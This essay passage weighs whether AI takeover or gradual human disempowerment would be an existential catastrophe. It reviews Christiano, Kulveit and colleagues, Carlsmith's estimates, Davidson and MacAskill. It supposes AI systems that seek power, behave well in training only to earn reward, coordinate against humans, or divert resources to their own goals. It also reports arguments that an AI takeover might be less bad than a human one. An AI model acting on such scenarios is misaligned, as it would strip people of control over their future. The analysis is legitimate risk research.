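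YouTube's recommendation algorithm may be a small case of this kind among AI systems. YouTube first built it to maximise clicks, and later changed it to learn from people's feedback. Banning social media would be very difficult, but YouTube replaced a bad proxy with a better one in a system that was already running. Owners face no special difficulty in changing a system that doesn't seek power.

Christiano later came to a similar view, writing that the catastrophic versions of Part I were a kind of "misaligned power-seeking" and that power-seeking was the main way the problem would become locked in. If that's right, proxies and competition can put society in a bad position, but keeping it there requires AI systems that act to keep their power. The whimper and the bang would then be less separate than the two-part story suggests.

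### How bad would the permanent world be?

Whether humans permanently lose influence doesn't determine how much value is lost. Clarke listed four possibilities, two of them better than the present. The table also applies the value and control criteria, which he did not use. The "cosmic endowment" is all the matter and energy that a civilisation from Earth could ever reach.

| The world that gets locked in | Compared with today | Value criterion met? | Control criterion met? |
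|---|---|---|---|
| Humans become far less powerful than AI systems and slowly go extinct, as some insects have under humans. | Much worse | Yes, unless what replaces humans has value of its own | Yes |
| Nobody suffers from disease or ageing, but people have no real freedom or understanding and live in addictive, unrewarding virtual realities. | Worse | Yes | Yes |
| Humans have some influence, but their values are one force among many, and they can use only 1% of the cosmic endowment. | Better | Borderline | Yes |
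| People improved the proxies along the way, so lives are fairly worthwhile, but humanity doesn't use the full endowment. | Much better | Depends on how much goes unused | Perhaps not |

Clarke thought that Christiano probably had the third of these worlds in mind, though he couldn't see why it should be the most likely. It is also the hardest to classify. It meets the control criterion, because humans no longer decide where civilisation goes, but whether it is a whimper in Bostrom's sense depends on whether 1% is a "minuscule degree" of what could have been achieved.

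If value is proportional to resources and nothing worthwhile is done with the other 99% of resources, then 99% of the possible value is lost. It seems reasonable to call that a whimper, although someone could insist that "minuscule" means one part in a million.

But value may not be proportional to resources. Suppose that 10^20 stars are within reach (a made-up figure) and that value grows with the logarithm of the number settled. Settling 1% of them, or 10^18 stars, would then achieve 18/20, or 90%, of the possible value. Someone who holds this view, perhaps because they care more about whether a flourishing civilisation exists than about its size, would not regard the third world as a catastrophe.

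Greaves's definition by expected value gives a different answer, which depends on how much value one expected before the failure. Let e be that expected value as a share of the best possible value, counting extinction as zero. Ending up with 1% for certain, as in the third world, means losing a fraction 1 − 0.01/e of that value. The loss is more than 90% only if e is above 10%, and more than 50% only if e is above 2%. An optimist who expected humanity to achieve a third of its potential would call the third world an existential catastrophe on either threshold. For a pessimist who expected 5%, the loss is 80%, so it would be an existential catastrophe only on the 50% threshold.

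*Existential risk*, an entry in the Alignment Forum's wiki, describes a whimper more loosely, as a future where humanity endures but achieves "only a fraction of our potential". The third world clearly fits this description, but so might a future that achieved half of what was possible, which is hardly what Bostrom meant.

Some readers doubted that either of the better worlds could last. Donald Hobson, commenting on Clarke's analysis, argued that pursuing most measurable goals hard enough leads to a world nothing like the present. A law-enforcement AI might start by improving education and reducing lead pollution, and end by rewiring people's brains to make them perfectly law-abiding. He allowed that things might first go wrong for decades in the way Christiano describes. Vanessa Kosoy argued that companies and governments have strong incentives to build AI systems that can plan far ahead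 in the open world, and that such systems would in the long term destroy all human value. If they are right, Clarke's third world would eventually turn into his first.

### Would it end in extinction?

Others think the story would probably not end in an existential catastrophe. In 2024, a critic on the forum LessWrong put the combined chance for both parts of the story below 0.1%. The critic counted only three outcomes as existential: human extinction, a permanent dystopia, and a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

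The critic argued that the story seems to assume AI systems that are each far from able to take over alone, or one would have done so already. Each also seems to run only a small part of the world, likely less than 1%. The systems work for owners with different goals, such as an American advertising company and the Chinese military, so they will often oppose one another. People deploy them years apart, which leaves time for complaints, lawsuits and regulation after each failure. If such systems fail separately and in different directions, the critic reasoned, the failures won't add up to the end of humanity. Some isolated peoples barely depend on modern technology, and Europe recovered from the fall of Rome in about a thousand years. Maintaining a permanent dystopia would also take a lot of coordination.

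The critic accepted that AI systems might act together to take over, but saw this as a separate danger. If so, the right response to Christiano's story would be ordinary regulation of how people use AI, like the EU's AI Act, rather than alignment research.

Commenters mostly attacked the assumptions. One replied that public outcry and lawsuits work only while humans still control the media and government. Later, AI systems would settle matters among themselves, including how much oxygen industry may consume, and human objections would count only if some of the systems cared about them. Another expected AI systems to cooperate at least as well as humans do, since an advertising system and a military one could both gain from a trade. A third put the chance of extinction at about 90%, arguing that humans have nearly wiped out chimpanzees without planning to, and that powerful systems that change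 the world a great deal without caring about humans would do the same to us.

After reading the replies, the critic acknowledged picturing weaker AI than Christiano had, and agreed that superhuman systems could cause human extinction if they held most positions of power and all worked together. The critic still thought this unlikely, because the systems would check one another. If an AI chief executive let a factory use up too much oxygen, an AI journalist would have good reason to report it, and an AI policymaker could act on it. But the critic was now less confident about setting any upper limit on the risk.

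The 0.1% and 90% figures differ mostly because each person imagined AI systems with different levels of capability, and neither figure is based on a model or data. The critic's reply seems right for the early part of the story, when people can still respond to what an AI journalist reports, but it is less convincing for the later part. An AI journalist whose owners reward it for readers' satisfaction is also optimizing for a proxy, and Christiano worried that all such checks might fail together in this way.

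Christiano's view of extinction was more qualified than either figure. He thought that if the only problem is specifying goals, people could probably build systems that avoid killing anyone, for instance by training them to take actions that produce videos people rate as acceptable. But he expected those videos to look fine even after things had gone badly wrong.

Another commenter told the critic that extinction was the wrong test. Humanity might survive, the commenter said, because the number of living humans is easy to measure, yet be stuck permanently in a badly run society it couldn't change. The critic objected that this would stretch "existential risk" to cover everything suboptimal, and the commenter then narrowed the claim to futures with astronomical suffering. Bostrom's whimper lies between these positions because it requires an enormous loss of what was possible but doesn't require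 anyone to suffer. Clarke's third world might qualify as a whimper, and it isn't on the critic's list of existential outcomes.

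## If humans lose control to AI, is value lost as well?

Christiano's whimper begins with a technical failure in which people can't build AI systems that try to do what their operators want. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humans could lose control even if each AI system does roughly what its owner asks and none of them plots to seize power. They call the result an existential catastrophe. Most of their argument is about how people would lose influence over society, so it matters how the paper connects that loss of influence to a loss of value.

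### Why institutions serve people

The argument starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, though far from perfectly. One reason is that people steer them by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. The other is that these systems can't run without people. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than deliberate steering. They think it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

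For over a century, about 60% of US GDP has paid for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. People can reliably buy coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas want wages, and customers can pay because somebody wants their work too. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to other tasks. If AI can do nearly all cognitive work better than people can, workers may have no other tasks to move on to. Most income would then no longer go to workers, and what the economy produces would depend less on what people want.

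States need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that wanted a skilled workforce and a motivated army had good reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people in the security services, who can refuse an order or join a coup. The paper's example of a state that needs its citizens less is the "rentier state", which is funded by oil revenue or similar income. It can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and citizens who pay no tax participate less in politics. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position, and it could also use AI systems as police and soldiers.

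Cultures need people to carry them, so an idea or practice that ruins its community usually disappears with it. This limits how harmful a culture can become. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas could keep one going without this limit, even if it was openly hostile to humans. Kulveit and colleagues give a mild example of AI systems carrying an idea. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on an erratic personality called Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about it, their reports became training data, and models from other companies could then take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

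Humans can lose influence even if nobody wants them to. As in Christiano's story, firms and states that limit their use of AI lose out to competitors. People also stop investing in skills that they expect machines to have soon, which speeds up their own replacement.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between the economy, the state and culture can spread damage as easily as they let one system correct another. For decades, for example, the tobacco industry used its money to influence both policy and public attitudes. Remedies can also move the problem from one system to another. If AI takes most jobs and the state supports everyone by taxing AI companies, people have an income again, but they rely for it on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. Similarly, a state that protects its citizens from manipulative AI media gains power over what they read and believe, which weakens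 their ability to hold it to account.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

The paper distinguishes two degrees of lost power, most clearly in its account of the state. Under relative disempowerment, the state works very well. Crime and petty corruption fall, tax revenue rises and public services improve. Citizens still vote and politicians still pass laws, but the politicians rely on AI advice about which laws to pass, how to write them, and even what the existing law is. Official bodies may need yet more AI to understand the decisions they review. Protests achieve little, because the state doesn't need the protesters' cooperation and can predict and prevent unrest. It can prevent a revolution in the same way, so people lose their last resort against bad government.

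Under absolute disempowerment, people lose basic freedoms as well. The state works for its own survival and growth, treats citizens as a nuisance or a security risk, and governs them by rules they can't understand without an AI's help. In the economic version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. People struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is rich, although entertainment and pleasant drugs may be plentiful.

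Relative disempowerment meets the control criterion if it is permanent, but nothing in its description shows that it meets the value criterion. Kulveit and colleagues come close to saying this when they discuss culture. They compare humanity's possible position to that of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever while their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. They write that such a future is "not obviously bad in and of itself", but they worry that people would be less able to stop it from becoming bad later.

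This makes human influence a safeguard, a view with some historical support. In a later discussion of the paper, one participant said that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, and suggested that this was because the governments needed them. If that's right, a society that doesn't need people has less protection against every other kind of failure, including AI systems with bad goals. On this argument, losing control makes losing value more likely, but we can't tell from it how likely.

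### From lost control to lost potential

The introduction to *Gradual Disempowerment* says that incremental progress in AI could lead to "a permanent disempowerment of humanity and an irrecoverable loss of potential". The claim about lost potential, which is the claim about value, needs its own argument, and the paper gives three partial ones in different places.

The most developed argument is about survival. People need land, food and energy, and without economic or political power they might not be able to get enough to stay alive. The paper explains how AI-run businesses could price people out of these necessities, and it concludes that human extinction is plausible. It also quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whose personal judgement is that there is a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that ends in extinction through pollution, resource depletion or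 war. If everyone dies, all future human lives are lost, and only something of value in what replaces humans could make up for that. But this argument covers only absolute disempowerment.

The important passage on the relative kind describes an economy in which people live at least as well as today but nearly all activity serves AI operations. The authors say this would still be "an enormous loss of human potential", because humanity could no longer direct resources toward ends of its own choosing. They therefore treat losing control as itself a loss of potential. They support this only by citing *The Precipice* (2020), in which the philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

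Ord's definition leaves this question open. Carlsmith (2021) points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that Ord used "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents that humans might create. If some AI systems were such agents, what they did with the resources could count as part of humanity's potential. And if Greaves is right that potential amounts to expected value, losing the ability to steer the future destroys potential only if the future is then likely to be much worse.

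The same passage gives a reason to think it would be. It describes vast computing infrastructure performing calculations humans can't understand, for goals that don't matter to them. If those goals are worthless, nearly all of the world's resources would be wasted, and this would be a whimper in Bostrom's sense even if people were comfortable. But a goal can be irrelevant to humans without being worthless, and the paper doesn't argue that these goals are worthless. Its standard for social systems is whether they satisfy what humans want, and a footnote leaves aside whether those systems are ethical or just.

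Bostrom's evolutionary whimper, which the paper cites as related work, could explain why relative disempowerment would lead to lost value. If competition determines what AI-run firms and states do, and nobody who cares about value can interfere, there's no particular reason to expect the results to be worth much. This seems to be the best argument for the link, but Christiano's objection about patient agents applies to it as well as to Bostrom's original argument.

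Kulveit and colleagues make a substantial case that humans could lose influence, and a partial case that absolute disempowerment would destroy most of what is valuable. They mostly assume that relative disempowerment would do the same.

### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith's 2021 report was an early attempt to quantify this step. To estimate the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, he divided the scenario into six claims and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

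Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Carlsmith worked, asked other researchers to review the report. Carlsmith collected their responses in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), which also covers a later survey by the forecasting company Good Judgment. The survey questioned 21 superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. The table gives the superforecasters' median answers from May 2023 beside Carlsmith's original figures.

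| Claim, given the ones above it | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works. | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use. | 40% | 20.8% | 58% |
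| Some of them seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

The last step lowers Carlsmith's total only slightly, from 5.4% to 5.1%. He wrote that he hadn't thought about this step very much, and he considered all the numbers tentative. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate steps. A higher probability for the last step can't explain the rise, because even 100% would only have brought the total to 5.4%.

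Carlsmith used the value criterion, taking an existential catastrophe to be an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take. He therefore had to ask whether AI systems that had taken power might create a good future. One reason to think so is that very intelligent agents might all come to want what is right. Carlsmith doubted this, because greater intelligence won't make a machine programmed to lose at chess start trying to win, or to reduce poverty. He was less sure about other possibilities, such as that the AI systems would have reasons to cooperate, would be conscious and enjoy their existence, or would partly share human goals, but he didn't investigate these in depth.

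His 95% probability of catastrophe also applies only to disempowerment that people didn't intend, not to every future without human control. Carlsmith denied that humans have "some deep right to power" over AI systems. He thought sharing power with them might eventually be the right path, as long as people chose it knowingly and freely.

One also can't simply apply Carlsmith's figure to gradual disempowerment, because he left out scenarios that don't centre on AI systems seeking power, and Kulveit and colleagues' scenario doesn't need any to do so. AI systems that mostly follow instructions would probably treat people better than systems that had fought them for control, which is a reason to use a lower figure. But in both cases nobody would have chosen the overall outcome, and Carlsmith cared a great deal about that.

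The reviewers disagreed widely. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the AI researcher Nate Soares wrote that 5% was much too low. His own figures imply a total of about 77%. He didn't estimate the last step separately, but put the chance of existential catastrophe at 95% once people deploy AI systems that seek power in unintended ways. The philosopher Christian Tarsney questioned the last step. He found it plausible that, in some of these scenarios, the AI systems would be taking power that humans should have given them.

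The superforecasters' median of 40% means that at least half of them thought permanent disempowerment would probably not be an existential catastrophe. The median doesn't show why. Some may have expected AI systems to run things well, while others may have had a stricter definition of existential catastrophe. If Carlsmith had used 40% for this step, his total would have been about 2.2%. But they disagreed with him far more about whether AI systems would disempower humanity at all, which they put at 5% and he put at 40%. Their medians for the separate steps multiply to about 0.2%, yet their median for the whole scenario was 1%. These can differ because the medians of separate answers don't have to multiply to the median of the total. Carlsmith said he had moved somewhat, but not heavily, toward their view.

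### Could people live well on property and trade?

One critic of *Gradual Disempowerment* argued that humans could lose power peacefully and still do well. They would own land, businesses and shares, which they could trade with AI systems or live on, as many retired people do. The law would protect them. Any one person today is far weaker than the rest of society put together, but most people don't live in fear of robbery or murder by everyone else, because society enforces laws against both. The critic pointed out that aristocrats lost influence as a class during the industrial revolution without each of them necessarily becoming worse off. (The critic also thought that the AI systems' own interests might matter.)

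Kulveit and colleagues draw a different lesson from the same history. They cite Beren Millidge's argument that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs despite their strong starting position, which suggests that owning capital isn't enough to keep power when technology changes quickly. Both sides could be right, since aristocrats may have lost control of the country but continued to live comfortably. The control and value criteria lead to different conclusions about such a case.

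The comparison with today's law is less convincing. One person who replied to the critic asked what humans could offer in trade if machines were better at almost everything, and the critic answered that they could offer property. But the same person also asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitats. A weak individual is safe today partly because the people who enforce the law have roughly similar abilities and need its protection themselves. AI systems might want secure property rights among themselves, but they wouldn't necessarily extend those rights to humans.

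Another doubt was that AI systems might manage capital better than people and eventually own almost all of it. The researcher Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, answers that people could have AI systems invest on their behalf. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who would be human. If they did earn wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, since it is easy to make more AI systems, and they would have little left to save. If their wages stayed above that cost, governments could tax their income at over 50% and give the money to people.

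A commenter objected that, by this reasoning, monkeys would have nothing to fear from humans as long as humans kept multiplying until all humans were poor. Davidson replied that the human economy isn't set up to provide for monkeys, whereas an AI economy would provide for its human owners.

Kulveit responded in the same discussion that property and taxation both depend on the state to enforce them, so people who live on investments or redistribution would need the state more than workers do. Davidson asked why, given that property already depends on the state completely. Another participant answered that a worker who loses their savings to theft can still earn a wage, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. This is a good reply because it shows that a mistake would be harder to survive, though it doesn't show that anyone would take people's property.

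Keeping people alive should at least be cheap. In another discussion of the paper, a sceptic put the cost of feeding everyone at around 1% of world GDP, and that share would shrink as AI made the economy bigger. One reply was that feeding people is a low standard, and that a company that spends money on people will still lose investors to one that doesn't. Taxes could solve that problem as long as a government wanted to collect them.

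If property law holds, people are probably safe from absolute disempowerment, but that doesn't guarantee that the future as a whole is valuable. People could live extremely well on a tiny share of all resources, much as in the third of Clarke's worlds, while the rest went to something worthless.

### Would everyone lose control?

Davidson accepts that AI could cost most people their influence. His main doubt is whether this would happen to everyone. He thinks the most convincing versions of the argument either depend on misaligned AI systems or leave a small group of humans in charge. A few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies. If AI systems are well aligned, these people can ask truthful advisers where events are heading, and they have strong reasons to cooperate to protect their own position. He thinks that all humans could in principle lose power even if alignment were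 solved, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. (He also thinks that well-aligned AI might make better decisions than people do, so handing over could be a good thing.)

Kulveit replied that this exaggerates how much the people at the top control now. A president or chief executive often serves the institution more than they direct it, and he expected its AI systems to serve it too. The UK does many things in the name of the King, who decides almost none of them. English kings once had a say over customs duties and could spend the revenue, but the tax authority that descends from their collectors is "His Majesty's" in name only.

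Another commenter thought this example supported the opposite conclusion. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed, James II tried something similar and was deposed, and later kings gave up their remaining powers with these cases in mind. That looks more like a violent takeover of some countries followed by surrender in the others. The commenter did think part of the change was gradual, because the best writers were mostly commoners, and some aristocrats who read them came to agree with them. In the same way, AI systems that produce most of the culture might persuade people to give up power.

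Davidson argued that people with money would control culture through what they choose to consume. Kulveit answered that culture shapes what people want in the first place. His example was anonymous social media accounts, run from India and Pakistan, that influence what Elon Musk thinks even though he is more than ten million times richer than the people running them. Davidson pointed out that humans would own the AI systems that produce culture, and that ideas that are bad for Musk have probably reduced his power. The example shows that people who aren't rich can influence the rich, but it doesn't show that the rich end up with less power overall.

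Another coauthor suggested that rulers might knowingly give up control. Someone might accept a deal to be rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI takes over and does as it pleases. Such deals would put pressure on everyone else, because even people who care about the long term must compete in the short term.

How far that pressure goes depends on whether keeping humans in charge reduces a group's power once or continually. Suppose one group of AI systems works for humans who insist on staying in control, while a rival group has no such constraint. If the constraint reduces the first group's power by 10% once, the group will always have 90% of what it would have had. If the loss is 1% every year, the group will have about 37% after a century and less than 1% after about 460 years. Nobody has measured the loss, but a sceptic discussing a model like this suggested that it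 was their main disagreement with the paper, since they expected a one-off loss and the paper seemed to predict a continuing one.

### Could people fix the problems as they appear?

An AI takeover or a coup may not be obvious until it is too late to stop. Davidson argues that people could watch gradual disempowerment develop, learn how it works, and use powerful AI to help fix it, so he would leave most of the work until then. He also doubts that AI could remain slightly misaligned for long, because companies would have millions of AI systems working on alignment at over a hundred times human speed while disempowerment was still under way. If those systems were aligned well enough to help, each generation would improve the next. If they were so badly aligned that they sabotaged the work, the danger would be power-seeking AI rather than gradual disempowerment.

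Kulveit and colleagues think that people might not recognise the harm in time, and that the process could weaken the ways societies correct their mistakes. Measuring how much influence people still have would help, but an official who saw it fall would still need the power to act. One of the group also asked why leaders who could get good advice today so often choose bad advisers; truthful AI would similarly be of little use to people who preferred flattery.

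Davidson agreed that a threat to people's lives differs from the loss of a better future, and thought it more plausible that AI advisers would fail to warn people about the second. This weakens his argument about timing in the case that matters most for the value criterion. People notice hunger and repression and have strong reasons to resist them, but if they are richer than ever, they may not notice that most of the world's resources are going to waste, or may disagree about whether it is a waste.

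Davidson himself tried to make the strongest case for the paper's conclusion by working out how such a future might come about. In his scenario, about twenty leading AI companies compete across several power blocs. To keep up, people have to use AI systems that do a little for their owners and divert more than 99% of the resources to the systems' own goals. These systems don't try to seize power. People adopt beliefs that excuse this, such as that the AI's projects are as good as anyone's, or that nobody should worry about what happens in twenty years. They also prefer AI systems that play down the problem. The people in charge don't coordinate to stop it, because they expect to live well and have come to believe that nothing is being lost.

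In this story people lose control and the future loses nearly all its value, yet nobody has to die or even become poor. It adds the step that *Gradual Disempowerment* leaves out by specifying where the resources go and assuming that the AI systems' goals are worthless from a human point of view. Davidson found it coherent and more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. Cultures often change radically because older generations die, which might no longer happen, and he expected so few people to hold power that they could probably agree to stop.

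## Can value be lost while humans stay in control?

Davidson doubted that everyone would lose influence, mainly because a small group might keep it. If he is right, some humans would still decide where civilisation goes, and the value of the future would depend on what they wanted.

Value can be lost while humans stay in control in Bostrom's scenario where a few people control the first superintelligence. He counted it as a shriek or not depending on their values. Humans are also in charge in his crunch scenario where a world government stops technological progress. That government might be run by a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement, and use surveillance or mind control to protect itself from revolt.

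Neither case is a whimper, because nothing declines gradually. But value could also be lost slowly under human rule. A tolerant posthuman government might ban one valuable activity after another over thousands of years, until nearly all were banned and nobody could reverse the bans. That would fit Bostrom's definition of a whimper, even though humans stayed in charge throughout.

### A billionaire with obedient AI

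In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter imagined a random billionaire who takes over the Earth using AI systems that obey him, and kills almost everyone who doesn't share his ideology. He then has himself uploaded and lives a very rich life. The commenter thought that humanity's potential would "technically" be fulfilled, and that gradual disempowerment was therefore a problem but not an existential threat by itself.

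Someone else found this disgusting and replied that such a world would terribly impoverish human diversity and values. The commenter answered that "human potential" doesn't depend on what the surviving humans value or how much their values differ. The commenter argued that the concept of existential risk is workable only if an existential catastrophe gets in the way of practically everyone's goals.

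This is the most minimal control criterion, since it requires only that some human remains in charge. The motive is understandable, because extinction would ruin almost any plan, whereas people disagree about nearly everything else that might make a future good or bad. But a successful coup serves the goals of whoever carried it out, so by this standard no coup could be an existential catastrophe. That would exclude permanent dictatorship, which Greaves treats as a case a definition should capture.

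Under Greaves's definition, whether this is an existential catastrophe depends on what the billionaire would do next. If he went on to fill the galaxy with flourishing people, he would have committed one of the worst crimes in history without causing an existential catastrophe. If he cared only about his own comfort, nearly all the expected value would be lost.

### Is a human ruler better than an AI ruler?

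In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), which he labelled a rough research note, Davidson leaned towards thinking that a takeover by AI would be less bad than a takeover by a human who used AI.

Davidson first compared how humans and AI systems acquire their values. Evolution favoured humans who were selfish whenever they could get away with it, and people still often benefit from selfishness. Developers can monitor an AI system throughout its training and try to reward only good behaviour. Davidson thought that the AI systems of early 2025 were already kinder and more honest than most people, and he expected future systems to live up to human moral standards better than the average person does.

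But an average person wouldn't try to take over the world, and an average AI system might not either, so the comparison has to be between the humans and the AI systems that would try. Davidson used a graph to show why this matters, and it can also be shown with made-up numbers. Suppose human values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. AI values have a better mean, 1, but a standard deviation of 2, because people know much less about how they will turn out. Any human or AI system that scores below −1 tries to seize power. About 16% of each group falls below that line, but the humans below it score about −1.5 on average and the AI systems about −2.1. AI systems could therefore have better values than humans on average, while those that took over had worse values than the humans who would.

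Davidson then argued that this picture was too simple. Whether an AI system seizes power depends mostly on whether it accepts correction and respects the law, and only partly on how good its long-term goals are. Training might therefore fail to make it cooperative but still give it fairly good goals. A human who seized the world would probably be unusually self-obsessed and callous, and might be sadistic or want revenge. Davidson saw less reason to expect those traits in an AI, though he allowed that a ruler with complete security and enormous wealth would have less to gain from treating people badly. He also put a lot of weight on competence. An AI capable of taking over would be unlikely to make very damaging mistakes, such as mishandling threats, though a human ruler could avoid them by taking an AI's advice.

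Davidson's optimism about AI values depends on how companies train future systems. He expected much of that training to consist of automated tasks, such as writing software, with automated rewards. Such training could teach an AI to dislike falling behind schedule, for instance, rather than to be kind. An AI with drives like that might waste large parts of the future, though he still expected it to create a lot of value by human standards.

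The most serious objection in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* was that an AI smart enough to take over would behave well in training whatever its goals were, because good behaviour earns the reward. Its good behaviour would therefore be very weak evidence about what it would do with power. Several commenters thought Davidson's conclusion might hold if alignment is easy, but not if it is hard.

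Another commenter argued that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human tyranny to cause human extinction, and that people who survive under a tyrant might one day have a better society. A sceptic replied that past conquerors such as Hitler needed their followers' cooperation, but a ruler with advanced AI could kill more than 95% of humanity and replace them with machines he preferred. The commenter answered that most human desires beyond physical needs, including the nasty ones, are about other humans. A tyrant wants people to love him or cower before him, and machines might not satisfy that desire. The sceptic expected AI companions to be funnier, braver and more attractive than humans, so a dictator who didn't care about people might well prefer them.

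The most important disagreement for the value criterion was about distant resources, because nearly everything a civilisation could use is far from Earth. One participant thought that even terrible rulers rarely care what happens in other galaxies, so most of the universe might be pretty good even if the part near the dictator was bad. Another replied that a ruler who wanted to live as long as physics allows would send out probes to turn all reachable matter into stored energy for himself.

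No experiment can yet settle whether a human takeover or an AI takeover would be worse, and it seems reasonable to be much less confident about this than either side is. But a human takeover could clearly lose most of what is valuable, and that makes it a problem for the control criterion whether or not an AI takeover would be worse. One commenter wanted to broaden the question beyond individual dictators, and wasn't confident that US government control of the world would be good either.

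### Losing value without a tyrant

The philosopher William MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures* that even a free and prosperous civilisation could miss most of what it might have achieved. He wrote the essay series for Forethought, an Oxford research organisation, and Fin Moorhouse coauthored two of the essays.

MacAskill divides the value of the future into two factors. "Surviving" is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, such as through extinction or permanent disempowerment. "Flourishing" is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids that loss, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. A future is worth 10% of the best one if it is as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction.

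Suppose the chance of surviving is 80% and flourishing is 10%, which is close to MacAskill's own view. The expected value of the future is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best feasible future. Removing all risk to survival would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Raising flourishing to 100% without changing the risk would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. The comparison depends on survival being fairly likely. In the discussion of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill pointed out that if flourishing is 10%, the two gains are equal when the risk of catastrophe is 90%.

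The 10% figure needs defending, because many people would expect a rich and free society to do much better. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. There is no war, animals suffer very little, and nature has recovered. These people control their own society by any ordinary standard.

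A future in which humans stay in control could still have a flaw that nobody living in it notices. Society might have banned the most valuable experiences as unnatural, much as most countries ban most recreational drugs. It might have filled the world with blissful beings who have no friendships or understanding, when those also matter, or devoted vast resources to rich and varied lives, when only happiness matters. It might also treat digital minds badly, or stay in one solar system when it could have settled billions of galaxies.

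Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that such flaws multiply rather than add. Suppose a future scores 0.9 out of 1 on each of five factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Multiplying the scores gives a value of about 0.59. If one score falls to 0.1, the average score is still 0.74, but the value drops below 0.07. When the five scores are random numbers between 0 and 1, the expected value is only about 0.03.

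The size of the loss also depends on how value relates to resources. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so if value is proportional to resources, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the value possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most views which put an upper limit on value also make a near-best future hard to achieve. On one natural version of such a view, the future could lose more than half its possible value if even a very small share of resources were spent on bad things.

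These fractions can be misleading. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warned that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one might sound barren but could be wildly better than the world today. Anyone who takes the fractions at face value should also prefer a gamble with a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction to many seemingly wonderful futures, even if those were guaranteed. Moorhouse and MacAskill recognise that this isn't intuitive. Someone who rejects the gamble has some reason to doubt that the wonderful futures are worth so little.

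It is also unclear whether a mediocre future would be an existential catastrophe. With MacAskill's figures, the expected value of the future is 8% of what is possible, so a future worth 10% is slightly better than expected and involves no loss on Greaves's definition. Bostrom instead compares the future with what was possible. By that standard 90% of the value is missing, though the remaining 10% may be too much to call "minuscule".

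*Better Futures* is weakest on whether anyone can do much about flourishing, and MacAskill calls doubt about this the best argument against his position. A critical essay, *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, accepts that events this century could have very lasting effects, but finds no evidence that people can predict whether those effects will be good. For example, a space treaty signed now might prevent a better one later. This objection doesn't show that the gap in flourishing is small, but it is a strong objection to making flourishing a priority, because even a huge gap matters little in practice if nobody knows how to close it.

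The essay also objects that scores between 0 and 1 leave out futures worse than extinction, such as one in which humans spread suffering wildlife across the universe. If such futures are likely enough, giving humanity more power could do harm, which makes human control look like an even less reliable guide to value.

### Can the control criterion be repaired?

A defender of the control criterion could reply that "human control" means control shared by many people, which rules out rule by one billionaire. The billionaire's world would then be a catastrophe whatever he did with it. Moorhouse also thinks concentrated power looks bad in practice, whether people are trying to reach the best futures or just to improve ordinary ones.

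Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* gives one reason why the number of people who hold power might matter. The more there are, the more likely it is that one of them is a "bodhisattva", someone strongly motivated to pursue the correct values. That person could then trade with the others, if their goals don't compete for the same resources. The essay estimates that this benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of powerholders, up to about a million. Going from ten to a thousand would therefore help about as much as going from a thousand to a hundred thousand, and going from a million to everyone on Earth would add very little.

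In this argument, shared control is good because of its effect on value. That makes it a proxy for value, and the proxy can fail because a large majority can be wrong. Many countries today hold free elections, yet tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year.

Sharing power widely can also leave nobody able to control the overall outcome. A *Gradual Disempowerment* coauthor was unsure whether giving everyone a fully loyal AI representative would solve this problem. If local governments were in an arms race, their AI diplomats might negotiate an end to it. But the diplomats might instead race to make binding threats, or the less sophisticated ones might refuse a complicated agreement for fear of losing power under it.

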